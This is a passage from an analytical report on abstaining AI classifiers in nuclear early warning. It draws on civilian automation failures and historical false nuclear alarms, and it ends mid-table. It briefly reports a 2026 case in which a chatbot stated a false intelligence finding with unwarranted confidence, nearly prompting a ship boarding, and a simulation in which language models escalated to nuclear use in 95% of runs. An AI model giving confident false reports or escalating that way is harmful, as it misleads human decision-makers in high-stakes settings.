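The wildlife and aircraft experiments used lay participants with little at stake. Bondi and colleagues paid participants £7 regardless of accuracy. They also tested two wildlife specialists, who both did better when they knew that the model had abstained. However, Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results will hold for other data or levels of expertise. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the general public is a fair substitute for the junior military staff who would identify aircraft. That is plausible for a task anyone can learn in five practice rounds, but less so for the work of a warning team that sees missile launches on every shift.

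Higher stakes may reduce over-reliance without removing it. When participants in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* earned money for accuracy, they asked for AI advice less, suspended judgement somewhat more and gave more correct answers. But AI advice still reduced their willingness to suspend judgement by about as much as it did without the payments. The payments were small, and no experiment can reproduce the stakes of a nuclear warning.

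A recent incident suggests that serious stakes and professional training are not enough to stop people from relying on false AI output. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated in the US military during the war with Iran and wrongly stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command had used a language model to generate the report, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. One incident cannot show how often trained staff make this mistake, or whether they would have made it without AI.

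### The leader at the end of the chain

Officers in a warning centre can examine sensor data, but a president may have only their conclusion. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin objects that a president at the end of a fully automated chain would have nothing independent to check the system's recommendation against. The system could not usefully explain its reasoning either, because its knowledge is a vast set of numbers that people cannot interpret. Automation bias would make the president even more likely to accept the recommendation.

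Abstention does not solve this problem. A president who received "undecided" from such a system would know that it had reached no verdict but would have no basis for reaching one. If the president's response depended only on the system's score, software could apply the same rule just as well, so a person improves the decision only by adding something the system lacks.

Lin's argument is weaker if the president has other knowledge, and most presidents would know whether a crisis was under way, which can greatly change the probability of an attack. But political knowledge cannot reveal a broken sensor. To detect one, someone in the chain needs separate access to the sensors and enough time to use it. Lin lists time for human review as one mark of a lower-risk use of AI, and a warning system would not have that time in the last minutes before impact.

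In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the psychologist Paul Slovic and Herbert Lin (2026) argue that even a president with accurate information might weigh it badly. They describe two limits of human judgement. People's concern for victims does not grow in proportion to the number of victims, which Slovic and Lin call psychic numbing. People also focus on immediate goals, such as stopping an attack, at the expense of remote consequences such as famine. Slovic and Lin expect AI to make both problems worse by delivering warnings, images and reports faster than people can absorb them.

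*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win, and about a nuclear strike that would end it sooner without further American troop deaths. Support for the strike was 31.6% when it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% when it would kill 2 million. When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for using one or the other rose to 40%. Seeing a worse option had made the smaller strike look more acceptable.

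The participants were lay people considering a nuclear first strike in an imaginary war. They did not have to judge whether a warning was real, so the experiment is weak evidence about how a president would respond to an abstention. It does support the narrower point that removing false information does not ensure a sound decision. Even a perfect OOD detector would not reduce psychic numbing. The decision could also depend on the order and form in which staff presented the options, including whether "wait for radar" appeared beside the options to strike.

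The players in the best-known simulation of nuclear crises from 2026 were language models, so its results do not show how people would respond to a machine's abstention. The models turned to nuclear weapons in 95% of the simulations, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026).

Slovic and Lin want institutions to protect leaders from their own worst impulses. One proposal, by a researcher named Post, appears in *Risky Business*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative. It would require presidents to consult a wide range of advisers before using nuclear weapons, unless the decision is urgent. The rule would not apply to a missile warning, because that is urgent.

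## Observations of deployed systems that abstain or hand over

No public account describes an abstaining classifier used in a missile warning chain, so evidence from deployed systems must come from other fields. Earthquake warning is the closest civilian case, because software must judge sensor data within seconds and nobody has time to check the result. Automated systems in eye clinics, cars and aircraft have handed difficult cases to a nurse, a test driver or a flight crew, who had from weeks to a fraction of a second to respond.

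### Earthquake warnings

An earthquake sends out fast, weak waves followed by slower ones that do most of the damage. Warning software estimates the earthquake's position and size from the first waves and alerts people before the slower ones arrive. If the damaging waves travel at 3.5 km per second, they take about 29 seconds to reach a town 100 km away, so a warning issued ten seconds after the earthquake starts leaves about 19 seconds to take cover.

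Lightning, traffic or a faulty cable can make a single seismometer register shaking. The Japan Meteorological Agency therefore does not warn the public until at least two stations have detected an earthquake, though it sends single-station forecasts to specialised users such as railways. This rule prevented a false public warning on 1 August 2016, when electrical noise at one station near Tokyo produced a forecast of a magnitude 9.1 earthquake in Tokyo Bay. Some trains stopped and some phone apps passed the forecast on, but the agency withdrew it within a minute.

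The same rule had failed three years earlier. On 8 August 2013, noise from a seabed seismometer coincided with a magnitude 2.3 earthquake in Wakayama, which was too weak for people to feel. The software combined the two and estimated a magnitude of 7.8, an earthquake that would have released nearly 180 million times as much energy. The agency warned 34 of Japan's 47 prefectures.

In January 2018 Japan's meteorological agency warned the Tokyo region of strong shaking after its software mistook two small earthquakes for one large one. The two had struck distant parts of the country at almost the same moment, and all the seismometers had worked correctly. Ground software that combines tracks from several missile warning satellites could make a similar mistake during a burst of launches, and an out-of-distribution detector that examined each track separately would find nothing unusual.

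The American earthquake early-warning system, ShakeAlert, covers California, Oregon and Washington. It has nearly 1,700 stations of its own and also uses data from neighbouring states such as Nevada, according to a news article posted by the office of California congressman Kevin Mullin. Its main detection software normally needs readings from at least four stations before it declares an earthquake.

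At 8:06 a.m. on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert issued an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada. People received it nearly 200 miles away in the San Francisco Bay Area, as Fang (2025), in *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada*, reported. There had been no earthquake. The US Geological Survey, which runs the system, confirmed this and published a preliminary explanation in January. USGS (2026) traced the alert to false readings from five stations:

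- Three stations produced false readings because communications between Reno and the processing centres malfunctioned.
- A fourth had a faulty seismometer.
- A fifth, in a city, had picked up local noise, which is common at urban stations but seldom strong enough to matter.

The five apparent detections therefore had only three separate causes. Suppose each kind of fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in a given minute. Four unrelated stations would then all give false readings in the same minute only one minute in a trillion. If three of the four share a communications link, a bad link and one noisy station have the same effect, and those two faults occur together one minute in a million. Ensembles have the same problem of shared errors, but here the common cause was in the connection rather than the models.

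ShakeAlert's operations team lead, Robert de Groot, told KQED that this was the system's first "through and through" false alert, although it had sometimes alerted too many people about real earthquakes. USGS acknowledged that the software's safeguards against such signals were insufficient. The agency plans to change how the software recognises and processes false triggers while keeping alerts very fast.

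California's governor linked the error to federal funding cuts and layoffs, while the Interior Department called it "purely technical". In *USGS Earthquake Alert Inquiry 12.10.25* (2025), a letter published by the office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, lawmakers asked why several stations had reported shaking at once and what safeguards existed.

A stricter rule would delay alerts for real earthquakes. A year earlier, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake had struck off Cape Mendocino in northern California, where few stations were close to the source. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* found that the software took 15 seconds to produce its first estimate, which was magnitude 5.6. Waiting for more stations would have taken longer. A minimum magnitude high enough to exclude the false estimate of 5.9 would also have excluded this first estimate of a real earthquake.

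Earthquake agencies can accept some false alerts because these usually only make people take cover for a minute. If a missed earthquake is 100 times as harmful as a false alert and there is no time to abstain, issuing an alert minimises expected harm whenever the probability of an earthquake exceeds 1 in 101, or about 1%. A threshold that low would be indefensible for a report that might start a nuclear war.

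Accounts differ on how long the correction took. Fang reported that USGS cancelled the alert after several minutes, while FOX Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen* put it at roughly an hour. In a nuclear warning, several minutes could use up most of the president's time to decide, and after an hour the warheads would have landed.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

A system with more time can abstain more often, but abstention creates work for others. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports this from 11 clinics in Thailand. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if untreated. Nurses had been photographing patients' eyes and sending the pictures to specialists, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. Google's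 system could grade a picture within minutes.

The system abstained if an image of the eye was too blurred or dark to grade reliably. In the first six months it rejected about 390 of 1,838 images (21%). Poor conditions were a major reason. A patient's pupils need to be wide open for a good image, but only two of the 11 clinics had a screening room that staff could darken.

Nurses had to retake rejected pictures, often while other patients waited. If the new pictures were also rejected, the study's rules required them to refer the patient to a specialist, so someone with healthy eyes could have to travel far and take time off work. The nurses found this frustrating because they could read some of the rejected pictures themselves. Nurses at some clinics discouraged patients from joining the study because a referral might cause them unnecessary hardship.

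Google's researchers and their Thai partners then changed the procedure so that a specialist would examine each rejected picture alongside the patient's medical records before anyone decided on a referral. The system still abstained, but the reviewer now had extra information and the patient could stay at home.

Abstention probably prevented some wrong grades. The rejection rate alone doesn't show how many, because the system would have graded some of the rejected pictures correctly. It does show that conditions where a system is used can determine how often it abstains. A warning classifier that abstained on 21% of 10,000 hot spots a day would leave 2,100 undecided, compared with 500 at the 5% rate assumed earlier. A test on clean recordings could easily miss this difference.

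The Thai procedure also depended on diabetic retinopathy progressing slowly. A patient can usually wait days for a second opinion without much harm, but a warning centre cannot set a doubtful track aside while it waits for a specialist's answer.

### The Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the software's decisions and reported in 2019 that the sensors had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact, but the classifier kept changing how it classified her.

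| Time before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Detected an object and classified it as a vehicle |
| 5.2 seconds | Reclassified it as "other" |
| 4.2 to 2.7 seconds | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" several times |
| 2.6 seconds | Classified it as a bicycle |
| 1.5 seconds | Classified it as "other" again |
| 1.2 seconds | Classified it as a bicycle in the car's path and began a one-second delay |
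| 0.2 seconds | Ended the delay, sounded an alarm and began to slow gently |

Herzberg was an unfamiliar input in the sense that Uber's designers had made no provision for pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk. The software therefore could not classify her as a pedestrian there and assigned her one of the remaining classes, none of which fitted well.

The changing labels were a usable sign of uncertainty, like disagreement in an ensemble, but the design made them harmful. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It also treated any object labelled "other" as stationary. It therefore failed to recognise that Herzberg was moving steadily towards the car's lane, which would have been a reason to brake whatever the object was.

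Uber had added the one-second delay because the software often detected hazards that did not exist, and braking hard for each one would have been dangerous. During the delay, the software held back its planned braking while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. In effect, it abstained for a second and did nothing by default. At 43 mph, the car travels about 19 metres in that time.

After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. By then hard braking could not prevent it, so the car slowed gently and sounded an alarm, then hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Two seconds before impact, the car was nearly 40 metres away. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared from 44 mph stops in about 28 metres, so hard braking could have stopped it in time.

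The test driver was supposed to take over in such cases but had been looking at a phone. The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety practices, including weak supervision of its drivers, among the contributing factors. Even an attentive driver could have done almost nothing in response to an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact, but might have noticed Herzberg before it sounded.

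Uber removed the delay and changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed. When Uber simulated the crash with the new software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The software could now act on an object's movement without a settled classification. A missile warning system could likewise keep tracking an unclassified object and predict where it will land, but this would give officers information, not a harmless action like braking.

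### Air France 447

A handover can also fail when the crew knows about it at once and has minutes to respond. Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The aircraft's computers compared three independent sets of speed measurements. When these became inconsistent, the autopilot switched off, followed soon after by the automatic thrust control. The flight controls also changed to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, a loss of lift from the wings. The 2012 final report by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, describes what followed.

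This was a sensible abstention, since an autopilot using false speed readings could have flown the aircraft into danger. But it left two surprised pilots to fly by hand at high altitude, at night and in turbulence, while the captain was resting. One of them raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. The crew never recognised the stall, although a warning sounded continuously for almost a minute. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot switched off, and all 228 people on board died.

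The speed readings were wrong for about a minute at most. For most of the descent the pilots had usable instruments but no longer understood the situation. The effects of an abstention can therefore continue after the data return to normal. The pilots also had more than the three minutes in which the American warning team must judge a missile.

The stall warning also had an abstention rule. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, its software treated the angle of the airflow over the wings as invalid and stopped the warning. The aircraft was stalled so deeply that its measured speed dropped below this limit, so the warning stopped when the danger was greatest. It sounded again when a pilot lowered the nose and the speed rose. The pilots may have taken this as a sign that lowering the nose was a mistake, though it was the correct response.

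The software had only rejected its input as unreliable, but the crew could not hear the difference between that and a finding that the stall was over. A missile warning classifier that dropped undecided tracks would create the same ambiguity. A separate signal for "no usable data" would avoid this, but would add one more message in an already busy cockpit or command centre.

European regulators ordered airlines to replace the type of speed probe that had failed on the flight. The BEA recommended more training in manual flying at high altitude and in stall recovery. It also asked regulators to review the stall-warning logic and consider requiring a direct display of the angle of the airflow. These measures addressed the sensor, the crew and the display, not just the decision to hand over.

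Most crews have coped with this kind of handover. The BEA examined more than a dozen earlier flights on which similar aircraft had lost reliable speed data, and none crashed. Those results support abstention by the autopilot, but a long run of successful handovers does not rule out a catastrophic one.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, a chatbot gave a definite answer when it should have expressed doubt, which led to a false report that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Lillis and Cohen, who broke the story for CNN, an analyst asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list, which had come from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence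 report and sent it out.

Nothing in this account suggests a rule for abstaining. The second use of AI may have made matters worse, because officers trust reports in the standard format. If the chatbot had expressed doubt in its first answer, the rewriting could easily have removed that doubt. An "undecided" label in a missile warning chain could disappear in the same way.

The chatbot had also merged two kinds of evidence into one conclusion, so readers of the finished report could not tell what each supported on its own. Richter and Tom describe this danger in systems that fuse satellite and radar data.

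Two of the four anonymous sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Officials discovered the error only when they looked into the report shortly before the operation, which they then called off. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) also reported the cancellation, based on CNN's account. One source called the report "entirely false". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product.

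The check worked because officials could go back to the original intelligence and stop an operation that had already begun. A ballistic missile cannot be recalled after launch. Officials also had reason to look again because boarding a Chinese ship was a serious step. An ordinary report might not have received the same scrutiny. One of the sources told Lillis and Cohen that such errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community.

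No fix has been made public so far. US officials told Lillis and Cohen that different parts of the government use different tools and have no common standard for verifying their output. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three senior Democratic senators asked for independent investigations by inspectors general. They wanted professional standards that would keep AI-generated errors out of intelligence reports, especially reports that could lead to action against a nuclear-armed country.

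### Comparison with nuclear warning

The cases differ in how much time people had and in what happened if nobody resolved the doubt.

| Case | Who could correct the machine | Time available | Result if nobody did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada earthquake alert | Nobody before the alert went out | None | People took cover needlessly |
| Thai eye clinics | Nurses and specialists | Days or weeks | Delayed treatment or a needless journey |
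| Uber test car | Test driver | 0.2 seconds after the alarm | Fatal collision |
| Air France 447 | Flight crew | 4 minutes 23 seconds | Crash |
| Chinese ship | Military officials | Until the boarding began | Confrontation with China |
| Nuclear warning | Officers, then the president | Minutes | Missed attack or mistaken launch |

Nuclear warning leaves as little time to respond as the accidents did, and it has no low-harm default like that of the earthquake alert. A car can brake and a patient can wait, but a government facing a possible attack has no option that is harmless in every case.

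People can also check the civilian systems' decisions against what happened. When no shaking followed the alert in Nevada, everyone near Carson City could tell that it was false. Thai doctors could examine a patient whose picture the system had rejected, and crash investigators could reconstruct each second from recorded data. Engineers used this information to fix the systems. A warning centre gets similar feedback on routine launches and false alarms, but not on attacks.

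None of the systems faced an opponent trying to fool it. Nobody planned the ice on the speed probes or the noise in Nevada that affected stations sharing a link. An enemy who knew that a warning system abstained when two sensors conflicted could try to create such a conflict during an attack.

Nuclear warning is better protected than most of these systems in one respect, because the American rule of dual phenomenology requires two different kinds of sensor. Flight 447's three speed measurements all depended on tubes that ice could block, and all five readings in Nevada came from seismometers. ShakeAlert does have a second method, which uses satellite positioning to measure how far the ground has moved, but it is most useful for very large earthquakes.

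An error rate for abstention cannot be estimated from these cases, because most of them became known through a failure. When an autopilot hands over to a crew without trouble, investigators do not write a long report. Only the Thai study counted abstentions over months of ordinary use, and its 21% applies to a particular camera, model and set of clinics.

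## Case reports of false nuclear warnings

American and Russian warning systems have repeatedly mistaken harmless events for nuclear attacks. Five of these cases are documented well enough to ask whether abstention would have helped. None of the systems used machine learning, so this section considers what a modern classifier would have done with the same data. An out-of-distribution detector would probably have flagged the Moon's radar echoes in 1960, and might have flagged the sunlight that Soviet satellites picked up in 1983. It would probably have missed the exercise data of 1979 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995, because both closely resembled real attacks. In 1980 a faulty chip corrupted messages that a detector on the sensor data would not have examined.

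### The Moon over Greenland, 1960

The first American radar site for detecting long-range missiles stood near Thule in northern Greenland. On 5 October 1960 its radars picked up echoes from the rising Moon, and the site reported a massive Soviet attack. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, puts the reported certainty at 99.9%. That equals the upper threshold in the first worked example of Chow's rule, so even that cautious system would have been about to report an attack.

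The site had started initial operation only four days earlier, according to the Air Force historian Ray in *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*. The Air Force had required the system to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects, but nobody had thought of the Moon.

Time's *Reaching for the Moon* reported that the Moon's echoes looked exactly like those of much nearer missiles. Commonplace Facts (2025), a popular history site, puts the reported distance at 3,500 km. A radar measures distance by timing an echo, which takes about 0.02 seconds to return from 3,500 km away and 2.6 seconds from the Moon. The radars sent out pulse after pulse, so the computers may have matched a late echo from one pulse with a much more recent pulse, which would explain the resemblance.

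The data also contained signs that something was wrong. In a television re-creation described by Time, more than a hundred objects appeared on the screens, but the computers could not show where they had come from or where they would land. An OOD detector trained on aircraft, satellites and meteors would probably have flagged them, and a check on motion could have done so too. The Moon crosses the sky at about a quarter of a degree a minute. A missile 3,500 km away and flying at 7 km per second covers 420 km in a minute, so it would either shift by up to seven degrees or come much closer.

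But Thule had no good way to follow up a flag. The design included a tracking radar, partly to reduce false alarms, but builders only started on it that month and finished in July 1961. Staff had to rely on the telephone. According to Scripps News' *That One Time The Moon Nearly Sparked Nuclear War*, NORAD called Greenland to have someone check the radar. In Commonplace Facts' version, a senior officer named Slemon asked where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was. Khrushchev was in New York for a United Nations meeting, which made an attack on the United States hard to believe. Wright notes that some accounts describe a calm check of the equipment and others something close to panic.

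The Moon's echoes were unfamiliar only because the radar was new. A few weeks of recordings would have made them familiar, and engineers fixed the problem in about that time. Many inputs are new to a sensor when it first starts operating, which is also when engineers have the fewest recordings for setting a detector's threshold.

### Exercise data in the live system, 1979

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and a backup command centre in Maryland showed a huge Soviet strike on American command posts and nuclear forces. According to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, missile crews received a preliminary warning, at least ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president on board.

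The false warning showed a simulated attack, but how the simulation entered the live system is uncertain. Most accounts blame someone who loaded a training tape by mistake. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) states that test data entered the live warning computers inadvertently. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, describes test software that "was inexplicably transferred into the regular warning display". In a letter to the Air Force chief of staff, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators had been unable to reproduce the fault after four months. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

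Herbert Lin uses this case in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* to argue against relying on AI to judge warning data. He argues that an AI that integrated all the early-warning sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the exercise for a real attack. A realistic exercise has to supply all the sensor data a real attack would produce, so those data cannot distinguish the two. Lin concludes that only a decision-maker able to look outside the sensor data could have recognised the warning as false.

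No method that works from the input alone could have distinguished the exercise from a real attack. A selective classifier would have been highly confident, because the data fitted the "attack" class. The members of an ensemble would have agreed with one another if they had all learned from similar simulations. An OOD detector trained on simulated attacks would have missed the exercise, and one trained only on routine launches would have flagged it but would have flagged a real mass attack just as readily.

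Exercise data that look like a real attack cannot change the odds between an exercise and an attack, just as a flag cannot change the odds between a fault and an attack if both raise it equally often. If exercise data leak into the live system once every ten years and a massive attack comes once a century, a leak is ten times as likely as an attack before operators see the data, and still ten times as likely afterward.

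In 1979, officers settled the matter by checking the sensors directly. Within minutes, they had examined the raw data from the infrared satellites and checked with the radar sites, and neither showed any missiles. The simulation had contaminated the computers that processed the sensors' reports, but not the sensors' raw data. Suppose that a blank satellite feed accompanies 99% of such leaks of simulation data and 1% of massive attacks. A blank feed then multiplies the odds of a leak by 99, from 10:1 to 990:1.

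Lin's conclusion therefore holds for an AI that receives everything through the contaminated computer, but it is too strong as a general rule. An AI that also received the satellite and radar data by separate routes would have had evidence contradicting the computer's output, and even a simple program could have compared them.

Such a comparison is a cross-check, not OOD detection, because it compares a reported attack with the measurements that should lie behind it instead of with the training data. The exercise closely resembled an attack, but no measurements lay behind it. A cross-check needs no examples of attacks and can catch a perfect imitation, provided that the imitation enters the system after the point where the raw data branch off. If an exercise or an enemy fed matching false data into every sensor's output, the cross-check would not detect the error, and Lin's argument would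 apply in full.

NORAD officers later told Senator Gary Hart that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start, according to the National Security Archive. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes some of this scepticism to low tension between the superpowers. In a crisis, officers might have needed more than a blank screen to conclude that the warning was false.

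An abstaining system would have changed little, because the officers already treated the warning as unconfirmed. The fighters and the command aircraft might have stayed on the ground if the first report had been labeled "undecided", but in a real attack the same label would have delayed them. NORAD later moved its testing to a separate site for $16 million, a repair unrelated to classification. An earlier request for a separate test computer had failed for lack of funds.

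### A faulty chip, 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more missiles, and then it cleared. The fullest public account is *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980).

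Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, reports that the missile count displayed in Nebraska jumped from 2 to 200 and stood at 2,020 six minutes after the first false display. Twelve minutes after the first display, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles. Soon afterwards it showed 220 land-based missiles, all supposedly landed already. NORAD's screen never showed an attack.

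The fault was in a device that prepared NORAD's messages to the other command centres. To check the lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A failing chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random.

Officers concluded within minutes that the data were false. Hart and Goldwater list three reasons:

- The sensors had detected no missiles.
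- The numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce.
- The command centres were receiving different numbers.

This case produced the strangest data of the five. Almost any detector that examined the incoming messages would have flagged a count that jumped between zero and 2,020. The differences between command centres also worked a little like disagreement between models in an ensemble, although the centres were comparing copies of one message rather than separate judgements.

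A detector in the usual place would have missed this fault because the chip corrupted the messages after NORAD's computers had analysed the sensor data. A classifier running on those computers would have correctly reported no attack and flagged nothing. NORAD also had no display of its outgoing messages. To catch the fault, engineers would have needed a check on those messages or a detector at the receiving end.

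After the 3 June error, engineers installed a program meant to detect and block a repeat. Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The false missiles reappeared, the program failed to block them, and bomber crews started their engines for the second time that week. In hindsight, an obvious rule would be to distrust a display that keeps producing missile counts made up entirely of 0s and 2s. Only 15 of the counts from 1 to 9,999 fit that pattern, so such a display is almost certainly broken, but nobody had any reason to write the rule before the chip failed.

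Strategic Air Command had decided well in advance to put its bombers on higher alert after any missile warning, however unlikely it looked. Brown (1980) explained to Carter in *False Missile Alerts* that this was necessary because aircraft on the ground would have only minutes to escape. The policy in effect escalates every doubtful case as a possible attack, which is reasonable when the response is to start engines, since crews can switch them off again.

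On 3 June, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat. Convening a senior conference had automatically triggered the take-off.

Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. While staff looked for the source of the false missiles, they might have dismissed real ones as false too. Brown similarly told Carter that repeated false alarms must not lead people to ignore a real one. An abstaining classifier could create this problem by itself if it produced many undecided reports shortly before an attack.

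NORAD changed the format of its test messages and added software to check that outgoing messages matched the original data. The rule for bombers also changed. According to *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), Strategic Air Command would now wait until NORAD reported medium or high confidence in its system, or until warning data arrived directly from the sensors. The bombers' response therefore depended on a cross-check, which added some delay.

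### Sunlight over Montana, 1983

The Soviet Union designed its warning satellites so that reflected sunlight would not trigger false alarms. The satellites viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, near the edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile would appear against black space. Light reflected from the ground or low clouds had to pass through a lot of air, which absorbed most of it.

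Shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, the warning system reported one missile launch, then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, calculated that the satellite Cosmos 1382, the main missile field in Montana and the sun were in a straight line at the time. High clouds probably reflected sunlight directly into the satellite's infrared sensor.

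It is hard to say whether an OOD detector would have flagged these data. The alignment was rare, and Forden suggests it may have been the first since the system became operational a year earlier, so the recordings would have contained few or no similar images. But a real launch also looks like a small, bright infrared spot over a missile field. If the detector's features recorded little beyond brightness and position, the reflections could have appeared in-distribution.

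A check on motion would have had a better chance of catching the error. Forden and colleagues describe how American satellites compared each bright spot with measurements taken ten seconds earlier and later. In ten seconds, a real missile usually moves into another square of the image, each about 1 km across, while most natural signals hardly move.

Engineers could also have calculated in advance when the sun would line up with a satellite and a missile field. During those minutes the system could have abstained and given the reason, much as Shaya proposes for radar angles with no recordings. However, the United States could have made the same calculation and attacked during those minutes. The Soviet Union apparently dealt with this by stationing another satellite over the Atlantic, so that at least one of the two always had a view free of reflections. Programmers also rewrote the software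 to filter out such signals, according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*.

#### The computer's confidence and Petrov's doubts

The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, recalled in later interviews that the system had given the alarm its highest reliability rating. Such a rating can measure how well a signal matches the expected pattern of a launch, but it cannot account for causes the designers never considered. A selective classifier using the same rating would therefore not have abstained.

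Petrov nevertheless judged the alarm false, for three reasons reported in Russia Matters and Physics Today: he expected an American attack to involve a massive barrage, not five missiles; he distrusted the new satellite system; and the ground radars showed nothing.

Some of these reasons were weaker than others. The satellites could give about 30 minutes' warning and the radars about 15, so even in a real attack the radars would have shown nothing for roughly the first 15 minutes. Petrov reasonably distrusted such a new satellite system, but he would have had the same reason to distrust a true warning.

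Petrov judged the alarm false mainly because it showed so few missiles, and he assumed that an American attack would be large. Forden points out that the same reasoning could have led to disaster if the clouds had produced hundreds of reflections. It would also have failed if the United States had opened a war with a few missiles aimed at Soviet leaders or radars. Petrov's judgement was correct and took courage, but a designer could not safely turn it into a rule that treats small attacks as false.

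An unresolved warning might have done less harm than popular accounts suggest. Pavel Podvig, writing on his website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), describes at least three levels of assessment above Petrov's command centre and argues that the Soviet Union did not plan to launch on warning alone. In his account, the General Staff would at most have issued a preliminary command that prepared the forces to retaliate, then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

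This contrasts with the article Podvig wrote with Forden and Postol in 2000, which called the incident "all but disastrous". His later account rests on a detailed description of Soviet procedures and deserves more weight on this point, though he grants that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm. If Podvig is right, the safest part of the Soviet system was its default of leaving a warning unresolved until the first warheads landed. A country can rely on such a default only if enough of its weapons would survive the attack.

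### A research rocket, 1995

The warning of 25 January 1995 began when Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage Black Brant XII rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. On Russian radar, the rocket was indistinguishable from a Trident, a missile that American submarines carry.

Forden and colleagues reconstructed why the rocket resembled a Trident missile on radar. Its first two stages fell away below the radars' view. The burnt-out third stage then rose into view, trailing the rocket at about the distance and speed of a Trident's discarded first stage. The fourth stage matched a Trident's second stage in height and speed, and the rocket ejected its nose cone at about the same point in its flight as a Trident does.

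An OOD detector would probably not have flagged this track. A detector trained on Andøya's earlier research rockets might have flagged it, since the rocket was a new configuration. But a warning system's training data would have to include real or simulated Trident tracks, and the rocket's track matched those. The radars' resolution was too low to record the differences between the rocket and a Trident, so adding models to an ensemble would not have recovered them.

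The context was much more unusual than the data. Only one missile appeared, and it was heading away from Russia. Yet its path crossed the route that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow, so a warhead exploding high above the atmosphere could have blinded the radars to a larger attack behind it. Applying Petrov's argument that a real attack would involve more than five missiles would have been dangerous if the threat had been real.

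Abstaining could have used up all the time left for a decision. According to Forden and colleagues, missiles from submarines in the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow less than ten minutes after radar first detected them. Russian leaders reportedly followed the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert. A classifier that answered "rocket of unknown type" would have been right, but it would have given the leaders no new information.

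Western analysts believe that the satellites resolved most of the doubt. They were monitoring the American missile fields and detected no launches, which made a large attack with land-based missiles very unlikely, though they could not rule out Trident missiles launched from the Atlantic or the Pacific. In this case the cross-check needed two kinds of sensor, because the radar had detected a real rocket and rechecking its data would only have confirmed that.

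Norway had notified Russia of the launch weeks earlier, but the message never reached the warning staff, as Scientific American (1997) reported. A program that compared each new track with a list of announced launches could have provided a possible innocent explanation within seconds. It would need its own safeguards, since an enemy could announce a research flight as cover for an attack.

Opinions differ on how dangerous the episode was. Forden writes that Russia was briefly poised to launch a full-scale attack. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated, for the first time, his "nuclear football", the case that connects the president with military advisers. Russian experts replied that the episode proved their system worked. The official details are still secret, and the public information is consistent with both views.

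### The five cases side by side

The table's third and fourth columns are judgements about what would probably have happened with a modern classifier that used the methods described so far.

| Case | What was unusual | What might have flagged it | If the system had abstained | What resolved it |
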